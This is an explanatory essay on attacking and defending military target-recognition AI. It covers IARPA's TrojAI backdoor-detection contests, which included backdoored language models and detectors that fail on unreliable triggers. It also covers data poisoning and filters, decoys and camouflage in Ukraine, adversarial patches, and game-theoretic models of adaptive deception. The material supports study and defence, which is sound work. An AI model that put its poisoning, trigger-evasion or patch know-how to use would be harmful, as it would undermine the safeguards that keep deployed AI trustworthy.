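An army that buys a finished model may have no access to its training data. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, therefore ran a programme called TrojAI to look for backdoors in the models themselves. The programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, describes a series of contests that began in 2020. The organisers trained some clean models and some with backdoors, and research teams submitted programs to tell them apart.

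Most of the programs used one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but was much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably forces a particular output, and finding one marks the model as suspect. This took far more computing but was arguably more successful.

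The organisers scored each program by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The best trigger-inversion programs scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in the four image-classification contests of 2020 and 2021, and 0.96 in a 2022 contest on finding objects in images. In 2024 the best score was 0.71 for models that detect hackers' control signals in network traffic and 1.00 for language models.

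That perfect score came from an easy case, in which a fixed phrase produced a fixed reply. One winning program tried each possible first token of a reply and checked whether the model produced the rest with unusual certainty, as models do with sentences they have memorised. The organisers had also included only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. They later tested the best programs from the four leading teams, all with perfect scores, on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in a contest on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had reduced the scores only slightly. Still, an attacker who can try more than once may not need a reliable trigger, since one that works 40 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of working at least once in five independent tries.

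Clean models also caused false alarms, because a classifier can learn accidental shortcuts, such as the muddy ground in the tank photographs. An enemy can exploit such a shortcut much as he would a planted trigger. If only one in a thousand of the models that armies buy had a backdoor, even a good detection program would raise mostly false alarms, as with the deceptive reports at the headquarters.

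Removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues. TrojAI scored attempted repairs on backdoored models with the formula

score = (fall in trigger success ÷ original trigger success) × (accuracy after repair ÷ accuracy before repair).

A repair that cut the trigger's success rate from 98 to 10 per cent and the model's accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent would score about 0.85, although the trigger would still work one time in ten. The organisers could calculate the score because they had planted the triggers. A buyer who does not know the trigger cannot directly measure whether a repair worked.

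Language models remain the hardest case because an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger, which leaves far too many possibilities to search. TrojAI also left models with more than 7 billion parameters largely unexamined, and many models now in use are much larger.

### Checking where the data came from

TrojAI's original scope did not include finding poisoned data before training, but Reese and colleagues recommend sourcing data carefully and checking where models come from as part of a layered defence. A provenance record shows who collected an item, with what equipment, and who has changed it since. An engineer can use a digital signature to confirm that a photograph is the same file that the camera produced.

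Such records work well against an outsider who alters stored files, but less well against an insider with authority to sign. They do not help with the extra lorries on the road, because the photographs of those lorries would be authentic. They are also hard to apply to public datasets and ready-made models, which no single organisation can fully check.

Filtering means removing suspicious items before training. If a filter catches a share c of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant

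250 ÷ (1 − c).

The attacker would need to plant 2,500 documents if the filter catches 90 per cent and 25,000 if it catches 99 per cent, which might make the attack impractical or too conspicuous. But an attacker who knows how the filter works can write documents that will pass it. Souly and colleagues see one advantage for the defender, who can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned documents.

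Random gibberish is also easier to filter out than other kinds of poison. Reese and colleagues describe attacks on image classifiers in which no single training example looks suspicious. In other attacks, the trigger is an ordinary feature such as a red car, and the attacker changes only the labels. A filter that is too strict about removing unusual data could also discard the few pictures of real decoys the army has, because those are unusual too.

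### Has anyone poisoned an enemy's data in wartime?

No confirmed wartime case of data poisoning appears to be public, although Chinese military authors have written about attacking an opponent's data. In March 2025 Bastian said that nobody had demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in practice in operational settings. Military work on the subject includes arguments, such as Simpson's, and tests on simulated data, such as Strom's comparison of poisoning with adversarial examples.

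The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. A victim may never discover a backdoor, and the attacker would want to keep it secret so that he could use it again. It would be even harder to confirm that a military had deliberately shaped what its enemy observed in peacetime. Armed forces kept radar modes in reserve long before their enemies used machine learning, and an outsider who sees a new mode in wartime cannot easily tell whether its owner was hiding it from a classifier, from human analysts or from both.

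## How do decoys and camouflage defeat systems that recognise targets?

An enemy without access to the training data can still control what a trained classifier is shown. He can build a decoy with the features the classifier relies on, or alter a real vehicle until it no longer resembles the training photographs. If he knows enough about the model, he can compute a pattern that exploits its errors and print it on the vehicle. Decoys and disguises require only paint, plywood and some idea of how the other side searches for targets, and armies have used both in Ukraine. Computed patterns appear mainly in research papers, and they have been less reliable outdoors than in digital tests.

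### Decoys that copy the right features

A classifier that has learned only to find aircraft will mistake a decoy for an aircraft if the decoy has the features that distinguished aircraft in training, such as swept wings and a narrow body on a pale surface, however crude the rest of it is.

Russian forces painted fighter jets on the ground at their airfields. Justin Bronk, an airpower expert at the British defence think tank RUSI, thought the paintings might draw off Ukrainian attack drones whose simple cameras recognise aircraft by shape, according to a comment reproduced in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields*. The paintings were therefore probably meant to fool machines. People who studied satellite images recognised them as fakes, but a program that compares outlines has little information to distinguish a flat picture from a real aircraft when the camera points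 straight down. Bronk's comment concerns the paintings' probable purpose and is not evidence that a drone ever attacked one.

A solid replica can pass a closer look. On 26 January 2026 a Russian BM-35 drone hit a full-size model of an F-16 fighter at Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine, about 200 kilometres from the front. According to SOFX's *Russia's Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026), analysts who watched the video noticed drooping wings and an air intake that was angular rather than rounded like the real one. The Russian unit called the target a mock-up for training ground crews, but a commentator replied that it was a plywood decoy made by Apate, a Ukrainian volunteer group. The Ukrainians may not have meant to deceive anyone if the model was there for training, and the Russians were not deceived if they knew what it was before they launched. The drone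 filmed its approach until the last seconds, so any deception was probably aimed at a person watching the video, although software may have helped to find the aircraft.

Ukraine's decoys of the American Patriot air defence system are more clearly meant to fool people. Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two American air defence officers, write for the Modern War Institute at West Point that jamming and air defences have pushed both sides towards cheaper reconnaissance drones, so Russian analysts must rely on low-resolution video. At that resolution, painted wood and parts from broken equipment look real enough. A team stays near each decoy to move the false radar and launchers as a real crew would.

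Real Patriot units also strictly limit their radar transmissions, which makes a silent decoy more believable. Suppose real radars transmit 80 per cent of the time that a Russian receiver is listening, and decoys never do. A decoy is then five times as likely as a real radar to be silent (1 ÷ 0.2). If real radars transmit only 10 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.1 (1 ÷ 0.9), and silence is almost useless for telling them apart. Software that sorted radio signals would face the same difficulty as a human analyst.

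Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and perhaps five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still defending itself with Patriots. Alexander and Burlison take the mismatch as proof that the decoys work. Decoys probably explain some of it, but propaganda, honest error and counting a battery's several launchers separately might too.

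### Shortcuts and the story of the tanks

Decoys and disguises are easier to make when the model has learned a shortcut. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data but is not part of the object, like the muddy ground under the tanks in the earlier example.

The usual example of a recognition system learning the wrong clue is a story about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks among trees. In the story, the network did well on photographs its makers had held back for testing but failed on new ones. The pictures with tanks came from cloudy days and those without tanks from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story explains the problem well but is poor evidence that it happens. Tellers disagree about the country, the decade and whether the clue was cloud, time of day or the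 photographic film, and nobody seems to have traced the story to a documented experiment.

Better evidence comes from changing an object's surroundings but not the object. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) trained a detector to find cars in overhead photographs. On unaltered images, its mean average precision was 56.2 per cent, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent where higher scores mean finding more cars with fewer false alarms. They then digitally inserted three strips around each car without covering it. Strips with a random pattern cut the score to 27.3 per cent, and strips with a pattern optimised against the detector cut it to 7.5 per cent. The detector's confidence in the cars themselves also fell, by about 21 per cent on average with the random strips and 86 per cent with the optimised ones.

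The detector evidently used the ground beside a car as well as the car itself. That can be sensible, because cars usually stand on roads and in car parks. But a deceiver can change the ground too, and the random strips required no knowledge of the model.

### Tyres on bombers

Around August 2023, old tyres began to appear on the wings of Russian bombers and strike aircraft (Thomas Newdick, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, TWZ, 2026). They were probably meant to confuse the seekers in cruise missiles or drones that compare the camera's view with stored images of the target. A person would still recognise an aircraft with tyres on it, but in September 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models struggle to identify one from above when tyres are on its wings.

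Moore's remark supports the general idea, but it was an unclassified example in a talk about data and models. It does not show how many missiles the tyres diverted.

### The striped lorries

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military lorries with bold white markings began circulating on social media. Newdick describes Ural and KAMAZ lorries painted in two patterns, roughly straight zebra stripes and swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. It resembled the dazzle camouflage that the Royal Navy introduced in 1917, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's range and course.

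Ukraine was then attacking Russian supply vehicles far behind the front. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), a Lithuanian report that draws on The Telegraph, singles out the American-made Hornet, a drone that costs about 4,000 euros. The Hornet partly automates its targeting with software trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. It was heavily damaging Russian logistics 30 to 180 kilometres behind the front, and Ukraine's attacks at these medium ranges had quadrupled between February and May.

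In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys, who works on navigation and drones at the University of Texas, says that stripes painted on lorries push them out of distribution, meaning that they no longer look like the classifier's training images. This might hide a lorry even if the software doesn't mistake it for something else, because recognition programs usually report an object only when its score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the stripes lower a lorry's score from 0.8 to 0.4, the program reports nothing.

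Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukrainian engineers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the paint. The AI experts Chapple consulted for *Zebra Trucks*, published by Radio Free Europe, also expected vivid patterns to work only for a short time. Retraining might even make the stripes a liability. Newdick points out that engineers could teach a drone to search for the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it.

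The stripes may also do nothing against thermal cameras. White paint contrasts with dark green in visible light, but a thermal camera responds mainly to infrared radiation, which a warm engine emits whatever the bonnet's colour. Newdick thinks infrared sensors may be unaffected by the patterns, particularly at longer wavelengths. The Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, quoted by Lrytas, suggested that a drone operator using a thermal camera might not notice the stripes at all. According to a comment reproduced in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), the effect also depends on how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint itself reduces the heat signature.

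Russian military bloggers were also unimpressed. The Czech report *Rusové nasadili na frontě „zebrovozy“* from iDNES.cz quotes one who joked that the stripes would help only if the lorries drove in a herd of zebras. Another doubted that they would confuse automatic tracking, which many drones use in the last seconds of an attack when jamming cuts the operator's link. A simple tracker stores a small picture of the chosen target and searches each new frame for the closest match, without having to recognise the target as a lorry. High-contrast stripes could make that match easier to find, so the paint might help tracking even if it weakens recognition.

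Human operators may limit how well this camouflage works. In July 2026, Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* reported that every drone still needed at least one human operator, and *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, from Humphreys's laboratory, noted that remote operators still flew the battlefield drones. An operator is unlikely to mistake a zebra-striped military lorry for anything else, and the stripes make it more conspicuous than plain green would. The stripes may still help, because software can draw the operator's attention to possible targets long before he decides to strike. Newdick supposes that the painters had this search phase in mind.

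Striped paint could help or harm, depending on how often the operator notices the striped lorries, as some invented figures show. Suppose software flags 80 per cent of plain lorries and 40 per cent of striped ones, while the operator independently notices 10 per cent of plain lorries and 50 per cent of striped ones. Drones would then find 82 per cent of the plain lorries and 70 per cent of the striped ones, so the paint would help. If the operator instead noticed 80 per cent of the striped lorries, drones would find 88 per cent of them, and the paint would do harm.

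Neither army has published the figures needed to decide between these cases. The monitoring group Tochnyi identified 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, but a count of strikes leaves out the lorries that drones never found. A useful comparison would need the number of striped and plain lorries on the same roads and the share of each that drones hit. Humphreys's laboratory is confident that such stripes can mislead optical recognition, but this expert judgement about how classifiers behave doesn't establish whether the stripes saved any lorries.

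The Russians also tried ordinary disguise. UNIAN's *И "зебра" не помогает*, a Ukrainian report based on Defence Express, describes a military Ural lorry in northern Crimea with a blue cab, an orange body and welded additions that made it look like a civilian tipper. The driver wore civilian clothes, and only the black number plate identified the lorry as military. This disguise could mislead both a person and a classifier, because it makes the lorry look like a familiar kind of vehicle that neither is supposed to attack. It also puts real civilian lorries in danger, and Defence Express called it a violation of international humanitarian law.

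### Patterns computed from the model

The people who striped the lorries apparently worked by hand and guesswork. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate instead. To make an adversarial example, he keeps the model's settings fixed and adjusts the photograph to raise the penalty that training tried to lower. In the notation used earlier, he looks for a change δ that makes

L(f(x + δ), y)

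as large as possible while keeping every part of δ small.

A simplified classifier shows why a small change can be enough. Suppose that the score for "tank" is a weighted sum of the numbers that make up the photograph:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

If the attacker may change each number by at most ε, he lowers the score most by moving each one the full distance in whichever direction reduces the total. The score then falls by

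ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose a classifier calculates a "tank" score by multiplying each number in an image by a weight and adding the results. A colour photograph 256 pixels square contains about 200,000 numbers. If each number ranges from 0 to 1 and every weight has a size of 0.001, changing each number by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by about 2. Most people would not notice the change, but it could easily turn a confident "tank" into a "lorry". Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the score by about 0.0045, because most of its effects cancel out. The calculated change is more than 400 times as effective because every alteration pushes the score the same way. Real classifiers are not simple sums, but for small changes many behave enough like one for the method to work.

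An army can try to fool a recognition system by attaching a printed patch to a vehicle. It cannot edit the enemy's images directly, so the patch must work in pictures the enemy has not yet taken. Researchers therefore place the patch in many images at different angles, sizes and brightnesses, and search for the single pattern that works best on average.

A decal designed to fool a recognition system works much less often when the same pattern has to work on every vehicle. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested this in simulated drone images, using a two-metre decal on the vehicle's upper surface to attack a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image. Printable patterns computed separately for each of 24 images succeeded on all 24, but a single printable pattern for all vehicles succeeded on only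 10. The individual patterns made the model miss large parts of the vehicle well away from the decal, while the general pattern mostly affected the area it covered.

The camera also loses much of the pattern. At the resolution Shrestha and colleagues used, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre decal was about 36 pixels wide. Their pattern was 256 elements wide, so about seven elements along each side merged into a single pixel. The loss increases with height. With the drone almost overhead, the decal succeeded 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres and less than 4 per cent of the time from 50 to 63 metres.

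Viewing angle matters because a flat panel looks shorter in one direction when seen from the side, and half as long at 60 degrees from the vertical. Across all heights, the success rate fell from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of the vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Light had a smaller effect in these simulations, with success rates between 11 and 17 per cent from morning to evening.

Printing limits the attacker because a printer cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. Shrestha and colleagues measured the colours of a particular printer and allowed the optimiser designing their decal to use only those. This restriction made the decal more effective against three of six segmentation models and less effective against two of four object detectors. The particular colours available seemed to matter more than how many there were or how vivid they were.

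The attacker also needs to know which model the enemy uses. Shrestha and colleagues optimised a decal against one segmentation model, where it succeeded about 15 percentage points more often than an unoptimised decal. On a second model that differed in only one main component, the advantage was about 3 points. An army that has not captured its enemy's software may have to optimise its decals against a substitute model and accept that they will work less well against the real one.

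### What patches do in tests

Any large object stuck on a car can confuse a detector, so a test of an optimised patch needs a comparison with an ordinary patch of the same size. In Woo and Lee's digital test, an optimised patch on the roof cut the detector's mean average precision from 56.2 to 6.0 per cent. A random patch in the same place cut it to 20.0 per cent, about 72 per cent of the drop caused by the optimised patch. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the optimised patterns, but their scores for the roof patch suggest that most of it came from the mere presence of an unfamiliar pattern. This result indirectly supports the idea behind the stripes.

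Shrestha and colleagues found even less benefit from optimising decals to fool four object detectors. Their optimised decals hid between 2.9 and 6.8 per cent of vehicles, while unoptimised decals of the same size hid between 1.1 and 4.9 per cent. Optimisation never added more than 2.6 percentage points. In the successful examples they show, the detectors' confidence fell from 0.57–0.90 to 0.42–0.49, just below the threshold for reporting a vehicle. Lowering the threshold slightly would have recovered those vehicles but caused more false alarms elsewhere.

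The same decals did better against some segmentation models, but how effective they seem depends on what they are compared with. On the model studied most closely, the printable decal succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time over the full test set. An ordinary unoptimised design had almost no effect, but a plain grey square succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time.

Woo and Lee also printed their patches and tested them on real cars. They put a sheet slightly over a metre long on the roof and took pictures from a building about 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. In the street, the detector's average confidence with the roof patch was between 20 and 34 per cent of its level without one. In the car park it ranged from 21 to 75 per cent. The strips around the car, which had reduced confidence most on the computer, did worse outdoors, where confidence remained at 43 per cent of its original level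 in one street test and 75 per cent in another.

These figures are the detector's confidence as a percentage of its original score, not detection rates. If a car originally scored 0.9 and the threshold was 0.5, a fall to 34 per cent of that score would hide it, while a fall to 75 per cent would leave it detectable at about 0.67. Woo and Lee had full knowledge of the detector, an older design called YOLOv3. Their results show that printed patterns can affect detection through a real camera from 60 metres, under conditions that favour the attacker.

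Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect from printed decals, but their test was too small to rule one out. It could exclude only success rates above 13.3 per cent, and the simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent. The earlier outdoor studies they review disagree with one another. Du and colleagues reported that patches on and near cars worked against an overhead detector, while Hartnett and colleagues concluded that such attacks were much harder than previous work had suggested.

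Higher success rates have come from easier settings. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers covered a 1:18 scale model car in patterned film and fooled three groups of recognition models in about 66, 71 and 73 per cent of tests. These rates were lower than in their simulations, mainly, they believed, because the simulated scenes differed from the real ones. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports success in every physical test, but the researchers projected the camouflage onto small 3D-printed scenes in near-darkness. This setup avoids most of the problems with ink, sunlight and distance that an army would face.

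### Radar recognition

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from radio echoes collected along the sensor's flight path, so paint is of little use against it and metal shapes matter more. A corner reflector, made of metal plates at right angles, sends radio waves back towards their source and appears as a bright point much larger than the reflector itself. Armed forces have long used these reflectors as simple radar decoys. Researchers now calculate where to place them around a vehicle so that the bright points make a classifier more likely to misidentify it.

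*SAIPAS* (2025), which proposes one such method, acknowledges that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a radar recogniser. Researchers commonly call the attacks "physical" because they model real reflectors, but the tests are simulated, so there are no field results to compare with Woo and Lee's cars. A vehicle's radar image changes a great deal as the sensor moves around it, so reflectors arranged to work from one direction may fail from another. *SAIPAS* tries to find arrangements that work from many directions, the same compromise that weakened the general-purpose decal. Other proposals rely on radar "stickers" or reflective materials whose physical properties remain uncertain, so it is unclear whether anyone could build them as modelled.

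## What happens to a detector once the enemy adapts to it?

The tests of decals and reflectors described above used detectors that stayed the same. In a war, both sides can watch the results and change what they do. If an enemy's missiles keep hitting hot objects and ignoring cold ones, a deceiver will conclude that heat matters and start heating decoys. The detector's error rate then depends on how the deceiver adapts.

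*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that methods for data that change over time do not solve the problem of an adapting enemy, because they do not allow the change to depend on the classifier itself. Game theory allows for this dependence, since it studies decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides.

### Launchers and heaters

Suppose an attacker searches for missile launchers with a thermal camera. One object in four is a real launcher and the rest are decoys. A real launcher always shows heat, but a decoy shows it only if the deceiver has fitted a heater. The attacker gains 2 by striking a real launcher, loses 1 by striking a decoy and gets nothing if he holds fire. A heater costs the deceiver 1, and each missile wasted on a decoy is worth 10 to him. Both sides know these figures, but each must choose without seeing what the other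 chooses.

Before heaters exist, heat identifies launchers perfectly. Among 100 objects the attacker finds 25 hot ones, strikes them all and gains 50.

This can't last once heaters are available. If the attacker strikes every hot object, a heater that costs 1 brings in 10, so the deceiver heats every decoy. All 100 objects are then hot but only a quarter are real, so a strike brings the attacker ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 1 = −0.25 on average, and he stops striking. The heaters are then a waste of money, so the deceiver stops fitting them. Heat becomes a reliable sign of a real target again, and the attacker resumes striking.

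An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. No all-or-nothing strategies meet that condition here, so both sides have to mix: the deceiver heats some of his decoys and the attacker strikes some of the hot objects. A side will mix only if its two options are equally good, because otherwise it would always take the better one. This requirement, applied to both sides, determines what share of the decoys the deceiver heats and what share of the hot objects the attacker strikes.

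For the attacker, let p be the probability that a hot object is real. He is indifferent between striking and holding fire when

2p − (1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/3.

If the deceiver heats a share h of his decoys, then

p = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75h),

and this equals one third when h = 2/3. For the deceiver, let s be the share of hot objects that the attacker strikes. A heater brings in 10s and costs 1, so he is indifferent when s = 1/10. The attacker never strikes cold objects, which are certainly decoys.

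At equilibrium, the 100 objects include 25 launchers, 50 heated decoys and 25 cold ones. The attacker strikes 7.5 of the 75 hot objects on average, hitting 2.5 launchers and 5 decoys, so he gains 5 and loses 5. An attacker with no thermal camera would also end up with zero, because he would hold fire rather than strike at random and lose on average. The camera still measures temperature correctly, but the likelihood ratio of heat has fallen from infinity to 1 ÷ ⅔ = 1.5. Its remaining effect is to make the deceiver pay for 50 heaters, a cost he recovers from the attacker's five wasted missiles. The deceiver also loses 2.5 launchers instead of 25.

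Mixed equilibria also occur in more complicated detection problems. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) analysed networks of 20 sensors in which some send false reports. With six such sensors, the game had an equilibrium in which each side kept to one fixed strategy, but with eight there was no such equilibrium and both sides had to randomise.

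### The cost of faking a feature

Now suppose that a heater costs 12. It gains the deceiver only 10 even if the attacker strikes every hot object, so the deceiver installs none. Heat still identifies launchers perfectly because faking it costs more than the deception is worth, and the attacker gains 50 from every 100 objects without hiding anything about his camera.

Below that point, making heaters more expensive leads the attacker to strike more often but doesn't make heat better evidence. At a cost of 9, the attacker strikes nine hot objects in ten instead of one in ten, and destroys 22.5 launchers instead of 2.5. But the deceiver still heats two thirds of his decoys, because that share depends only on the attacker's gains and losses. A hot object is still real one time in three, and the attacker still gains nothing on average. Heat becomes useful evidence again only when the cost passes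 10.

A feature that looks worse in old data can therefore be the better one to rely on. Suppose a second sensor looks for deep wheel ruts, which appear beside 90 per cent of real launchers and, by accident, beside 20 per cent of decoys. Among 100 objects, 22.5 launchers and 15 decoys have ruts. An attacker who strikes all of these gains 45 and loses 15, for a net gain of 30. On data from before the war, heat does better, with a net gain of 50. But if a heater costs 1 and faking ruts costs 12, the gain from using heat falls to 0 after the deceiver adapts, while the gain from using ruts stays at 30.

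These games leave out hiding. If the deceiver could cool a real launcher, the attacker could no longer safely ignore cold objects, and he would also need to know what the cooling required. In practice he has to estimate what each such measure requires of the deceiver, in time and risk as well as money. A decoy crew that digs false ruts every night, for example, spends time and risks exposing itself.

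### Spam that expects a filter

Dalvi and colleagues worked out an early version of this game for junk email. Their filter starts from the base rate of spam and multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each word, treating the words as independent. Each change to a message has a cost to the spammer, who looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that will get it through. If that cost exceeds the value of a delivered message, he leaves the message alone.

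The researchers tested this on 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words typical of genuine mail to each one, the filter missed all 481. A second filter was designed to account for the spammer's changes. For each incoming message, it estimated which spam messages the spammer would have changed into that exact message, and added their probabilities to the chance that it was spam. This filter missed 93 and blocked no genuine messages, while the ordinary filter had blocked two. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the second one missed 164.

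The second filter did well partly because it knew the simulated spammer's costs and method. The model assumes that each side knows the other's parameters. Dalvi and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess. The model also assumes that nobody has tampered with the original training data. An enemy at war hides what his decoys cost and how many changes he can afford, and he may also have shaped the training data.

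The deceiver's knowledge is incomplete too, but he can improve it. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that he knows the classifier perfectly, and ask how he could learn enough to beat it. They found efficient ways to do this against classifiers that add up weighted features, and showed that the methods work on spam data. A military deceiver can experiment similarly by setting out decoys with different features and noting which the enemy strikes, although each trial takes far longer than sending an email.

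Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep responding to each other. When the spammer could only add words, the contest never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer added innocent-looking words to his messages. The filter learned that these words now appeared in spam, so he dropped them. Once new spam no longer contained them, they looked innocent again, and he went back to them. In every round, the filter built to anticipate him did better than the ordinary one.

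### When the classifier is public

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) instead models a classifier that is public. A player called Jury publishes it, and a player called Contestant sees it and may then change his features at a cost that both of them know. Acceptance is worth 2 more to Contestant than rejection, so he changes them whenever he can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. Jury tries to classify people correctly by their original features.

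Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books to get them in. Suppose that each book costs 0.02, admission is worth 2 to a family, and the school wants families who originally owned more than 150 books. A family will buy up to 99 books, since the hundredth would bring the cost to 2. The school can therefore demand 250, and exactly the families it wants will find it worth reaching that number. Hardt and colleagues proved that a similar adjustment works whenever the cost of a change is the difference between a value for the new state and a value for the old one. The classifier's designer, whom they call Jury, then has to learn only one threshold from labelled examples, and can get as close as it likes to the best accuracy possible against an adapting opponent, or Contestant,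 with such costs.

For other kinds of cost, they showed that finding even a close approximation of the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to local optima, which are classifiers that no small change would improve. Under a similar assumption, finding even one takes more than polynomial time in the worst case.

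Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assigned a low cost to changing features such as the number of words, and ten times that cost to removing a web address or phone number, because a spam message without one no longer serves its purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one when there was even a small amount of gaming, including when the assumed costs were partly wrong. The gaming was simulated, so the test does not show how real spammers would behave. But the way they chose the costs also applies to military targets, since a launcher that never moved or fired would be easier to disguise but useless.

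Publishing a rule can help the side that publishes it. In the game with the cheap heater, suppose the attacker could commit to striking only 9 per cent of hot objects. A heater would then bring in 0.9 and cost 1, so the deceiver would fit none, and every hot object would be real. The attacker would gain 4.5 per 100 objects instead of nothing. In a war, however, the attacker could not keep such a promise, because once the deceiver stopped fitting heaters, the attacker would want to strike every hot object, and the deceiver would expect him to.

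War thus violates the model's assumptions that one side commits first and that both know the costs. Secrecy is not necessarily a substitute for these assumptions. Hardt and colleagues warn that information about a classifier may leak and that outsiders can often infer it from the classifier's decisions.

### Retraining until nothing changes

The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model, deploy it and repeat. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied where this process leads when the model itself affects the data. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that appears after someone deploys a model with settings θ. Each round of retraining then chooses

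θ_next = the settings with the smallest average penalty on D(θ_now).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε × β ÷ γ < 1.

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the settings change, β how quickly the slope of the penalty can change, and γ how sharply the penalty curves upwards around its lowest point. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most this number. If the number is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance by a factor of about 1,000.

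If the data respond too strongly to the model's predictions, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. A model retrained on the latest outcomes alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0. The all-or-nothing cycle with the heaters has the same form. When the chance that a hot object is real falls just below one third, the attacker's best choice jumps from striking all of them to striking none.

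The theory also requires that deploying the same model always produces the same data. A deceiver who learns, acquires a new decoy or captures a drone will respond to the same model differently in September than in May. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, notes that the theory assumes people's responses change smoothly and does not model what they want. An army deciding whether to buy heaters may not respond smoothly.

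Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, without further conditions, that methods which keep regret low also achieve performative stability. Regret is how much worse a learner does over time than the best fixed model chosen with hindsight. A stable detector may still be a poor one. At the equilibrium of the heater game, for example, neither side has any reason to change, yet the attacker's thermal camera gives him no advantage.

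Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining can find when the model's influence is strong. He splits the outcome into a stable signal that the model does not affect and a part that responds to the model's own prediction. In its simplest form, each round gives

next prediction = (signal + b × current prediction) ÷ (1 + d),

where b is the strength of the response and d is a penalty that engineers add to discourage large predictions. Retraining converges when the size of b is less than 1 + d. A deceiver makes b negative, since the more a detector relies on a feature, the less reliable he makes it. With a signal of 1, b = −2 and no penalty, a prediction that starts at 0 becomes 1, −1, 3, −5 and so on, in ever wider swings. With d = 4 it goes to 0.2, 0.12 and 0.152 and settles near 0.143. The detector ends up with a weak but correct preference for the real thing.

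The stable signal resembles a feature that is too hard to fake, and Hardt's result suggests that cautious retraining can find such a signal even among features that the deceiver manipulates. But his proofs assume that deploying a model changes only how often each kind of input appears and what outcome goes with it. A new type of decoy violates that assumption because it is a wholly new kind of input. If the signal and the response both keep changing arbitrarily, retraining may also have no single point to settle on.

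### When a lie leaves evidence

The heater game is a signalling game, which Pawlick and colleagues describe as a game between a sender with private information and a receiver who sees only the sender's actions. Here the sender knows which objects are real, and the receiver sees whether they are hot. In the basic version, a heated decoy looks exactly like a launcher. Real deceptions often leave some evidence, and adding an imperfect detector to the game shows how much that evidence matters.

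Suppose a heater again costs 1, and the attacker gets a second sensor that checks hot objects for signs of a heater. It raises an alarm on 80 per cent of heated decoys and, wrongly, on 10 per cent of launchers. If the deceiver heats all 75 decoys, 15 of them escape the alarm, as do 22.5 launchers. The attacker gains 45 − 15 = 30 by striking every hot object that raises no alarm, so he always does it. A heater is still worth buying, because it has a 20 per cent chance of drawing a missile worth 10. The deceiver therefore heats every decoy, more than he did before the detector existed, and the attacker wastes 15 missiles instead of 5. But the attacker is much better off overall, and the deceiver now loses 22.5 launchers.

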